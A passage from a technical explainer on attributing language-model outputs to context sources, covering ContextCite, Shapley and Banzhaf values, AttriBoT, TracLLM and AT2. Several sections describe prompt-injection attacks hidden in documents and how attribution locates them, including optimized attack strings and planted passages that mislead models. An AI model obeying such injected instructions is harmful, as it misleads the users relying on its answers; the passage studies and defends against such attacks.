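If only one sentence mattered and the measurements had no noise, the response's probability would be high only when a subset kept that sentence. Seven well-chosen subsets could then identify it, because seven keep-or-remove decisions give 128 different patterns, enough for each of the 98 sentences to have its own. Random subsets, noise and additional relevant sentences all raise the number of subsets required. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result from statistics that this number grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of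 sentences that matter and $d$ is the number in the context. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences would raise it by only 15%, while doubling the number of relevant sentences would double it.

In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages. Usually only a handful of the sentences changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more when removed.

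The sparsity assumption holds less well for single words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words as sources, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

Each random ablation also removes about half the context, so for the Antarctica context, 32 passes process about a sixth as much text as 98 nearly full ones. The passes can run in parallel and can be reused for every sentence of the response, so each extra target needs only a new regression. But a new response needs new ablations because the weights describe only one example, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry later pointed out.

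### The 2024 benchmark

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about individual Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA contains questions that require several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to summarize. They generated responses with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini and attributed each sentence of a response separately. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, the gradient norm, and the similarity between each source and the generated sentence, measured with a separate embedding model.

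With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods on both top-k drop and LDS, and it did better still with up to 256. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again did best.

ContextCite saved many more passes over leave-one-out on some datasets than on others. The average context had 166 sentences in TyDi QA, but 42 in HotpotQA and 32 in CNN DailyMail, where leave-one-out needs about as many passes as ContextCite. The circularity objection also applies to ContextCite's lead on LDS.

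### Checking answers, pruning the context and finding injected instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried three uses of their method. The first was helping a model check its own answers. They gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sources for an answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's probability of replying "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than it did when the model saw the whole context. They didn't compare this with sources chosen in another way, so some of the gain may come from the model having less to read.

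The second use was to answer the question again with only the top sources as context, which improved accuracy on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries. Removing the other sources probably helped because the model had sometimes found the right passage but misread it under the influence of the surrounding text. It can't correct an answer that was based on the wrong passage.

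The third use was to find instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, but most of the cases came from one attack:

| Model | Attack | Cases | Injected text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% |
| Phi-3-mini | Optimized string of characters | 22 | 85% |
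| Llama-3-8B | Optimized text around an instruction | 91 | 99% |

One of ContextCite's misses was arguably a correct attribution. The injected text was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize an article, but ContextCite gave the highest score for the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the injected text.

For the two optimized attacks, the researchers kept only successful cases, which were 22 of 1,000 attempts for Phi-3-mini. The results therefore show that ContextCite can often find the cause of a response that an attacker has already changed, but not that it can screen documents for attacks, since it ranks some sentence first in every document, including harmless ones.

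### What later comparisons found

Later rankings of attribution methods depend heavily on the test used. In 2026, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reported that ContextCite had the highest LDS on two question-answering datasets, for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out, had the largest drop when the top source was removed. Both results are what one would expect from the circularity objection. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) had found that their method could match ContextCite with a small fraction of the compute, but they measured how well each method recovered the top leave-one-out sources.

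*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared ContextCite with a Shapley method and the paper's own method, which uses early results to decide what to test next. Each method got the same number of calls to Qwen2.5-7B, and ContextCite did worse than the other two. In one test, removing its top three segments lowered the response's average log-likelihood by 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the Shapley method and 0.92 for the paper's own. In another test, the drops were 0.72, 0.99 and 0.99, respectively. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that ContextCite did better than a Shapley estimator, particularly with few ablations. The two comparisons used different models and data, so neither settles which method is better in general.

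Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. They prove an error bound for an algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out effects at once, but the bound holds only if the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens fade out. Both leave-one-out and ContextCite give low scores to passages that state what the model already knows. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that neither method reliably shows whether the model took a claim from a passage or remembered it.

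*Tokengeist* (2026) adapts ContextCite to long conversations with AI agents, using 64 passes per target. It ablates text by blocking the model's attention to it instead of deleting it, so the target stays at the same position in every ablation.

### Averaging over every possible replacement

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026, avoids having to choose between deletion, a placeholder and another model's guess. It considers every token in the vocabulary as a replacement and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The score of token $i$ is

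$$A_i = \log \frac{p(Y \mid X)}{\sum_u q(u)\, p(Y \mid X_{i \to u})}$$

where $X_{i \to u}$ is the prompt with token $u$ in position $i$, and $q(u)$ is the probability of $u$ given all the other prompt tokens. The method uses Bayes' rule to take account of the text after the token as well as the text before it:

$$q(u) \propto p(u \mid \text{text before}) \times p(\text{text after} \mid \text{text before}, u)$$

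Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If the original has a weight of 0.25, the denominator is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, and the score is 1.07. If the original has a weight of 0.95, the score is 0.04.

The score can't exceed $-\log q$ of the original token, so a token that the rest of the prompt makes obvious always scores near zero, however much the response depends on it. "York" in "New York City" would get little credit, as it would with a learned mask. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, which is sensible but not the same as whether the model used the token.

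A negative score means that the likely replacements would, on average, make the response more probable. This helped the researchers diagnose why Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The prompt began with the label "Passage", which the model's tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence", as in "Sentence". The model gave a clear answer when the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", and the same answer when they changed the label to the nonsense word "Passentence".

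They compared the method with five others, including leave-one-out, ReAGent and the older surrogate method LIME, on six small models. It usually ranked first or close to first, but the test used only seven prompts. The method has no settings to tune, so the researchers suggest using it as a reference when choosing settings for faster methods.

Trying every possible replacement for each token is far too slow for routine use. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so scoring a 40-token prompt takes about 5 million forward passes. The researchers plan to try only the most probable replacements, which should require considerably less computation. Scoring sentences this way would be harder, because no one can list every sentence that could appear in a given position.

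## Shapley values for prompts and passages

Leave-one-out measures a source's effect only when all the other sources are present, so it gives no credit to evidence that another source repeats. The Shapley value also counts the source's effect when some or all of the others are missing. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the sources, and the quantity divided among them is usually a rise in the target's log-probability.

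### Averaging over every order

Imagine starting with the question alone and adding the sources one at a time in random order, recording how much the log-probability changes at each step. A source's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For $n$ sources, this equals

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

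where $N$ is the set of all sources and $v(S)$ is the value of a subset $S$, such as the target's log-probability when the context contains only those sources. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before source $i$.

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four guarantees, which no other rule satisfies together:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the difference in value between the full context and no sources at all.
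- **Symmetry.** Two sources get the same score if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.
- **Null player.** A source gets zero if adding it never changes the value.
- **Additivity.** If the value is the sum of two quantities, each score is the sum of the scores for those quantities. One can therefore score each sentence of a response separately and add up the results.

The exact calculation requires the value of every subset. Each source is either in or out, so $n$ sources have $2^n$ subsets: 64 for six documents, about a million for 20, and about 3 × 10²⁹ for the 98 sentences of the Antarctica example.

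The simplest approximation is to draw random orders and average the changes. Each order takes about one evaluation per source, so 100 orders of 98 sentences take about 9,800 forward passes. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

### Repeated facts and facts that depend on each other

The table compares three methods on made-up contexts. In every row, the full context raises the target's log-probability by 4.

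| Sources | Leave-one-out | Linear fit on all subsets | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one fact | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 |
| Facts A and B, useful only together | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Fact A and two copies of fact B | 4, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1 | 8/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

In the first row, each copy comes first in a random order a third of the time. It adds 4 when it comes first and nothing otherwise, so its average is 4/3. The linear fit gives each copy less because it weights all subsets equally, and a copy adds 4 in only one of the four subsets of the other copies, the one where both are missing.

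In the second row, leave-one-out gives each fact 4, for a total of 8. In a random order, whichever fact comes second earns 4, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. But two unrelated facts that each add 2 would get the same Shapley values. An engineer who deleted one source and expected the log-probability to fall by 2 could see it fall by 4. Leave-one-out distinguishes these two cases, so computing both scores is useful.

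The gap between the linear fit and the Shapley value grows quickly with repetition. With $k$ copies, the Shapley value of each copy is $4/k$, while the linear fit gives it $4/2^{k-1}$. For ten copies, these are 0.4 and 0.008. An unrelated detail worth 0.5 would outrank every copy under both methods, even though the repeated fact is worth eight times as much.

*TracLLM* (2025), a method for long contexts, calls the first situation an existence game and the second a unanimity game. It proves that any group of text containing one of the key passages has a Shapley value above zero in both games. Leave-one-out does not guarantee a score above zero in the existence game.

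A linear fit can also produce Shapley values if it uses different weights. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that an equally weighted fit over all subsets gives the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a source's effect over all subsets of the others. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gives a subset of $s$ sources the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

This formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, which forces the fit to match both exactly. The three copies' weights must then add up to 4, so each is 4/3. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that the formula gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets because a single source's effect is easiest to see in them. For 98 sentences, the one-sentence subsets together weigh about 25 times as much as all the 49-sentence subsets together. ContextCite's random subsets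 mostly have close to 49 sentences.

### Choosing the value and the sources

For generated text, there are two main ways to define the value of a subset of sources. One is to keep the original response and compute its log-probability with only those sources in the context, as ContextCite does. The other is to generate a new response from those sources and measure how similar it is to the original, which also works when an API returns only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) describes several similarity measures, including the similarity between the two responses' embeddings and a second model's estimate of whether one response implies the other.

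Generating new responses takes more compute, and the scores depend heavily on how the responses are compared. If removing a sentence changed Rackers' shortest field goal from 21 to 27 yards, the two responses might differ only in that number and count as nearly identical. Answers with the same meaning can also receive different scores. When Patel and colleagues had a language model grade new answers, two equivalent answers received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs.

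One also has to decide how to group tokens into sources. A prompt of 40 words has about a trillion subsets of words, but if it consists of five sentences, it has only 32 subsets of sentences. *TextGenSHAP* uses a hierarchy of larger and smaller units to find important tokens in contexts thousands of tokens long.

However, grouping can change how credit is divided. Suppose two of the three copies in the first row come from one article and the third from another. The first article gets 8/3 in total and the second gets 4/3 when sentences are the sources, but each gets 2 when articles are the sources.

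Adding a copy of one fact can change the score of a different fact. Fact A scores 2 in the second row and 8/3 in the third, although the target depends on it equally in both. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the same effect for models with redundant inputs. They point out that it is often unclear whether two related inputs should count as one or two.

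### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the tokens of a prompt by deleting some of them, running the model again, and comparing the words of the new response with those of the original. The comparison uses TF-IDF, which counts each word and gives rare words more weight, so it ignores word order and treats synonyms as different words.

TokenSHAP always tries removing each token alone, then tries a random sample of other subsets. A token's score is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that don't. Despite the name, this is not a Shapley value. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that this kind of difference gives the Banzhaf value when every subset is equally likely, and that no other way of drawing subsets makes it give the Shapley value. For the three copies, the two averages over all subsets are 4 and 3, so each copy gets 1. With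 only single removals, TokenSHAP ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does.

To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the tokens, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores can't distinguish the inserted words, so their gap should be close to zero. It was about half of TokenSHAP's, which suggests that the test was noisy or that something else, such as prompt length, affected it.

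They also found that adding random subsets improved on single removals only when the sample included at least 40% of all subsets. For a ten-token prompt, that is about 400 responses.

### Random decoding and llmSHAP

Because models usually sample tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different responses. This affects methods that generate new responses, but not scores based on the log-probability of a fixed one. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out which of Shapley's guarantees still hold when responses vary.

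Efficiency fails if the method generates a fresh response each time it needs a value. With two sources, $a$ and $b$, the value of $a$ alone appears with a plus sign in the score of $a$ and a minus sign in the score of $b$, so the two terms should cancel. If one response generated from $a$ alone gives a similarity of 0.9 and the next gives 0.7, the total is off by 0.1.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
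|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh response every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stored response per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for fresh responses mean only that a source gets a score of zero if its measured effect is zero every time. With random responses, even a source that has no real effect on the model's response will usually have some measured effect, and so a nonzero score.

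Storing one response per subset and reusing it restores all three guarantees. For ten sources, it also cuts the number of responses from 10,240 to 1,024. But the scores then depend on a single random response per subset, and users may think the model is less random than it is, as Naudot and colleagues note. Averaging several responses per subset makes the scores more stable, but the scores add up exactly only if the method stores and reuses the averages. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (2023) shows that one can treat a noisy problem as an ordinary Shapley problem with adjusted, noise-free values, so the difficulty is estimating those values.

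The sliding window method needs even fewer responses. It tries all subsets of the sources in a small window of neighbors while keeping every source outside it, then moves the window along by one source and averages the results. A window of three over ten sources needs at most 64 responses. A window of one is the same as leave-one-out, and a window that covers all the sources gives the exact Shapley value.

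Small windows also produce some of the same errors as leave-one-out. With a window of two, the three copies in the table all get zero, because at least one copy always remains outside the window. In the last row, with the sources in the order listed, the two copies of fact B get 1 and 2 even though they contain the same information, because the first copy is in two windows and the second is in only one.

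Naudot and colleagues tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini. They gave it lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and scored each symptom by how much the response's embedding changed. They used the fresh-response Shapley scores as the reference. The stored-response method agreed with these scores most consistently, followed by the window of three and then leave-one-out. However, the reference scores are noisy, and they did not test whether the scores identified the symptoms that the model relied on.

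Noise is also a reason to use the Banzhaf value. *Data Banzhaf*, which is about valuing training data, calculates how large an error in the subset values must be before it can reverse the ranking of two clearly different items. By its formulas, for ten items, the Shapley value can withstand an error about 5.8 times as large as leave-one-out can, and the Banzhaf value can withstand one 16 times as large. The Banzhaf value withstands the largest error because it gives every subset the same weight, so no single error has an outsized effect. However, Banzhaf scores don't generally add up to the total.

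### TokenShapley

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid rerunning the language model by replacing it with a much simpler predictor. Their method has four steps:

1. For each token in the context, store the token along with an embedding of the text that leads up to it.
2. Embed the question and the response up to the target token.
3. Find the stored entries with the closest embeddings.
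4. Give a subset of entries a value of 1 if its nearest entries vote for the target token, and 0 if they don't.

In the experiments, only the nearest entry votes. If the target is "21", the nearest entry holds "27" and the second nearest holds "21", then the second entry alone predicts the target correctly, but adding the first changes the prediction to "27". The Shapley values are therefore 1/2 for the entry holding "21" and −1/2 for the entry holding "27". Because the voting rule is simple, the method can compute exact values without trying every subset. The computation grows linearly with the number of context tokens when one entry votes and quadratically when several do.

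The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, except for Natural Questions, where the paper reports a single set of figures. Hidden-state similarity matches tokens by comparing the model's internal vectors for them.

| Test | TokenShapley | ContextCite, 64 ablations | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, correct passage | 92.5% | not tested | 83.9% |
| Verifiability-Granular, correct passage | 82.2% | not tested | 70.8% |
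| Looking up random keys and values | 100% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Natural Questions, F1 for top five sentences | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.178 |
| News summaries, fall in log-probability | 1.01 | 1.38 | 0.72 |

In QuoteSum and Verifiability-Granular, people marked the source passage for each key term, so these tests mainly measure corroborative attribution. Only the news test removes the selected sentences and measures the effect on the model. ContextCite did better on that test, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it optimizes for that kind of test. With 8 ablations instead of 64, it scored 0.88.

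The size of TokenShapley's lead over hidden-state similarity also depends on whose figures one uses. With Mistral 7B on QuoteSum, TokenShapley was right 92.2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues measured 80.7% for hidden-state similarity, but that method's original paper reported 90.0%.

The scores are exact Shapley values for the nearest-neighbor predictor, which may not behave like the language model. If the model wrote "21" from knowledge stored in its weights, the nearest-neighbor vote could still attribute it to a "21" in the context.

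### Fair division and causal explanation

Shapley values are guaranteed to divide a total fairly, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a fair share is not necessarily a good explanation. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton thought the temperature was a better explanation than either mutation, because only the temperature is necessary.

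For a beetle with both mutations, this example has the same structure as the last row of the first table, so the temperature gets two-thirds of the credit and each mutation gets a sixth. The ranking is sensible, but the numbers don't show that long wings require the temperature and would still develop if one mutation were missing. The score of a sixth averages cases in which adding the mutation produces long wings with cases in which it changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues doubt that such an average is useful, since people usually want to know about particular contrasts.

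A version of the unnatural-text objection also applies to Shapley values, and it is especially serious for single tokens because every random order starts with an almost empty prompt. The model's response to two scattered words may reveal little about how it used the whole question.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defended a causal reading of Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things those inputs describe affect one another. Changing an input is therefore an intervention, provided the other inputs stay fixed or vary independently of it.

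Their example is a function that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, in data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Predicting a missing $x_1$ from $x_2$ gives $x_2$ a score of 1/4 when both are 1, while filling in $x_1$ without using $x_2$ correctly gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

Deleting a sentence from a prompt is an intervention in this sense, so differences between subset values are real causal effects on the model. This defense covers the effects being averaged, but it doesn't show that averaging them over all orders answers the user's question. *CAS* (2026), which applies the Shapley formula to interventions, describes the formula as "an allocation mechanism". That seems right, because the ablations measure the effects and the formula is one way to divide them up.

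A harsher critique, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), constructs cases in which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) reply in *The Explanation Game* that such flaws don't rule out Shapley values altogether, and propose redefining the scores to avoid these flaws.

Sometimes people want a fair division. Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to help search engines pay the publishers whose pages they use in generated answers. Under leave-one-out, three publishers that report the same fact could all receive nothing, while under the Shapley value they would receive equal payments.

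MaxShapley splits an answer into key points and has a language model grade how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is its highest grade on each point, averaged over all the points. If two sources support a point with grades of 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger source gets the other 0.3, so their scores for that point are 0.6 and 0.3. Sorting the grades is enough to compute these scores exactly.

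On 100 multi-step questions with six sources each, MaxShapley's top sources had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators chose, where 1 is a perfect match. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact calculation with regenerated answers. The grades measure support for the answer rather than influence on the model, so the method performs corroborative attribution.

Such a payment scheme would also need a rule for what counts as one source. If one of the three publishers put the same fact on two pages and the search engine counted each page separately, that publisher's share would rise from a third to a half.

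## Attention weights and other ways to cut the cost

Suppose the context has 500 sentences and the response has ten. The table shows how many times each method must run the model to score every sentence of the context.

| Method | For one response sentence | For all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2⁵⁰⁰ forward passes (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) | The same |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | About 50,000 forward passes | The same |
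| Leave-one-out | 500 forward passes | The same |
| ContextCite | 32 forward passes | The same |
| Integrated gradients, 20 points | 20 forward and 20 backward passes | Up to 200 of each |

Removal methods can reuse the same passes for all ten sentences, but a gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each target.

Backward passes also need a lot of memory because they reuse values computed in the forward pass. These values include the attention weights, one for each pair of tokens in each attention head. At 30 tokens per sentence, the context has 15,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so storing all their weights at two bytes each would take about 460 gigabytes, almost six times the memory of an 80-gigabyte graphics card. Doubling the context length would quadruple the memory needed for these weights.

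FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, avoids the problem by computing the weights in small blocks, discarding them, and computing them again when the backward pass needs them, so memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu et al., 2026) uses the same technique for attribution. It runs the model on the full prompt and again with the sources replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, then makes one backward pass. At each step inside the network, it replaces the slope with a ratio, much as AttnLRP does, but it divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input, instead of measuring both from zero. The scores add up to the total change, as they do for integrated gradients, but require only two forward passes and one backward pass.

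### AttriBoT: a faster leave-one-out

AttriBoT uses three shortcuts to approximate leave-one-out scores. One is to reuse computation. In an autoregressive model, the values computed at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so removing sentence 300 doesn't affect the first 299. AttriBoT stores the results for those sentences and recomputes only what follows the removed sentence. In theory this halves the computation. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with almost no change in the scores.

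AttriBoT can also score large blocks before small ones. Suppose the 500 sentences form 50 paragraphs of ten. Removing each paragraph in turn takes 50 passes. AttriBoT might then keep the three highest-scoring paragraphs, discard the rest, and remove each of the 30 sentences in turn. These later passes are so short that all 80 together process about as much text as 51 full passes. This shortcut works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA the correlation between the two was 0.97. But AttriBoT may discard two paragraphs that state the same fact, because leave-one-out undervalues duplicates.

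The third shortcut is to use a smaller model from the same family. The small model reads the large model's response and computes how probable that text is with and without each source. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated with those of Llama 70B at 0.94. The correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model, which needs about a seventieth of the computation. Models from other families did somewhat worse. A small model can also shortlist sources for the large one to score. The 8B model's top ten sources included 85% of those with exceptionally high scores under the 70B model.

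Together, the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. At that speed, agreement with the evidence that human annotators marked in HotpotQA fell by only 10%. However, AttriBoT preserved this agreement better than the large model's own scores. The annotations show which sentences support the answer, so the 10% figure probably understates the loss for someone who wants to know what caused the model to give that answer.

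### TracLLM: narrowing down a long context

*TracLLM* also begins with large blocks, but it scores them with Shapley values and keeps dividing them. To find the five most influential of 500 sentences, it takes these steps:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups. This gives eight groups of about 63 sentences.
2. Estimate each group's Shapley value, treating the group as one source.
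3. Keep the five groups with the highest values and discard the others.
4. Halve the remaining groups and return to step 2, until each group is a single sentence.

The search takes seven rounds, with at most ten groups in each. With 20 random orders per round, it needs 1,360 forward passes, compared with 10,000 for estimating every sentence's Shapley value from 20 orders. The passes also get shorter as groups drop out.

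*TracLLM* modifies Shapley's formula by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's effects over the random orders, instead of all of them. A fact that matters only in combination with another one then gets full credit for the orders in which it completes the pair. In the made-up contexts used earlier to compare Shapley values with other scores, each of the three copies would get 4 instead of 4/3, and each of the two facts that are useful only together would get 4 instead of 2. The scores no longer add up to the total effect, but they make influential sources easier to find. The full method also repeats the search with two simpler scores, leave-one-out and the response's probability with each group alone, and keeps the highest score for each source.

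To test the method, the researchers planted text in long documents that made Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer, then checked how many of the top five passages contained the planted text. On stories averaging 18,000 words, 96% of the passages TracLLM chose contained it, compared with 93% for Shapley values estimated from 20 orders. TracLLM took 645 seconds per response and the Shapley estimate took 4,280. In one example of 40,000 words, the Shapley estimate took 18 times as long as TracLLM. At about 11 minutes per response, TracLLM is practical only for investigating failures after they happen.

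A much simpler method, which measures the response's probability with each passage as the only context, did nearly as well on the same stories. It took 5 seconds and was right 95% of the time. It worked because each planted instruction could produce the wrong answer by itself. When the researchers planted two passages that misled GPT-4o-mini only together, the simple method found 14% of them, while TracLLM found 95%.

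### Why attention weights are tempting

The model already computes attention weights, so using them for attribution could make most of these extra passes unnecessary. For each response token, every attention head assigns the earlier positions weights that add up to 1, so the weights look like shares of credit. The simplest method averages them over all heads and all target tokens.

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using small text classifiers. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often disagreed with gradients, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights partly predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines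 explanation. Since then, researchers studying language models have mostly asked the narrower question of whether attention weights predict the effect of removing a source.

How well a plain average of attention weights works for attribution depends on the model, as the ContextCite tests on Llama and Phi showed. In AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues found that average attention matched leave-one-out about 10 points better on Qwen 2.5 72B than on Llama 3.1 70B.

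One reason is that attention heads do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote that Rackers' field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging weights all three heads equally, and for this sentence the highest average score went to a seemingly arbitrary token.

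Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, identify two other problems with attention weights. Within a passage, attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as periods, where they suspect the model collects information about the whole sentence. Averaging over all the passage's tokens dilutes this signal. Attention also spreads out when several passages say the same thing. If a head scores $m$ tokens identically, none of them can receive more than $1/m$ of its attention, so five copies of a decisive instruction could each rank below an irrelevant sentence. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the highest weight on any planted token fell as they added more planted passages while holding the total length constant.

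A high attention weight also doesn't show that the model used the text it attended to. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for heads that copy answers from the context. They replaced each head's output with its output on a corrupted prompt and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Among the heads that affected this probability, they chose one that focused sharply on the answer. Its attention alone identified the right passage more often than gradients or asking the model did. But when they replaced the answer in the prompt with something like a dash, so that the model answered from memory, the head still attended strongly to the replacement.

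### AT2: learning which heads to trust

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each attention head its own coefficient. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the score of source $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s), \qquad A_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\sum_{i \in s} a_{\ell h}(i, j)$$

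Here $a_{\ell h}(i, j)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to input token $i$ when the model generates token $j$ of the target $Y$. $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's total attention to the source, averaged over the target's tokens. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ determines how much that head counts. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 ranks sources in the same order as average attention.

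Suppose one attention head gives a relevant sentence a weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant one 0.1, while two other heads each give them 0.1 and 0.5. The average weight is 0.27 for the relevant sentence and 0.37 for the irrelevant one. A weighted sum with coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three heads gives scores of 0.62 and 0.20, so the relevant sentence ranks first.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times, each time blocking its attention to a random half of the input tokens. In each run, they recorded the probability of each sentence of the response. They started from equal coefficients and adjusted them so that the summed scores of the unblocked tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities. ContextCite has to run new ablations for every response, but AT2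 can reuse its coefficients for any later response from the same model.

Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes. After that, it computed an attribution for Llama 3.1 8B in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recompute attention weights that the model's implementation hadn't saved.

If ContextCite uses 32 passes per response and AT2 uses half a pass, AT2 becomes cheaper after $N$ responses, where

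$$64{,}000 + 0.5N = 32N, \qquad N \approx 2{,}030$$

So AT2 breaks even with ContextCite after about 2,000 responses. If ContextCite needed 256 passes for the same accuracy, AT2 would break even after about 250 responses. Compared with leave-one-out on the 500-sentence context, it would break even after about 128. These figures treat all passes as equal, but the general-purpose training prompts had at most 10,000 characters, so AT2 should break even sooner for people who work with longer documents. A researcher with a few dozen responses to examine would do better with ContextCite, as would anyone who changes models often, because each model needs its own AT2 coefficients.

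Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions with supporting documents. AT2 did better than average attention and the gradient norm on both top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score. It was about as accurate as ContextCite with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Its largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were mostly in the middle layers, while those for Llama were spread more evenly, which may help explain why a plain average worked worse on Phi. Training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences.

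They also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The sources were parts of the reasoning trace and any context, and the targets were sentences of the final response. The results followed the same pattern on questions about short passages and on opinion questions. All the traces were fairly short, because the researchers left out examples whose trace and response exceeded 4,096 tokens.

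In a third experiment, they used the scores to shorten the context. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, but only two are needed to answer it. Keeping the passages with the highest AT2 scores and generating the answer again improved accuracy more than choosing passages by average attention or by ContextCite's procedure with 32 ablations. The coefficients in this experiment were trained on HotpotQA, so the gain could be smaller on a task not used in training.

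### A test that AT2 was not trained for

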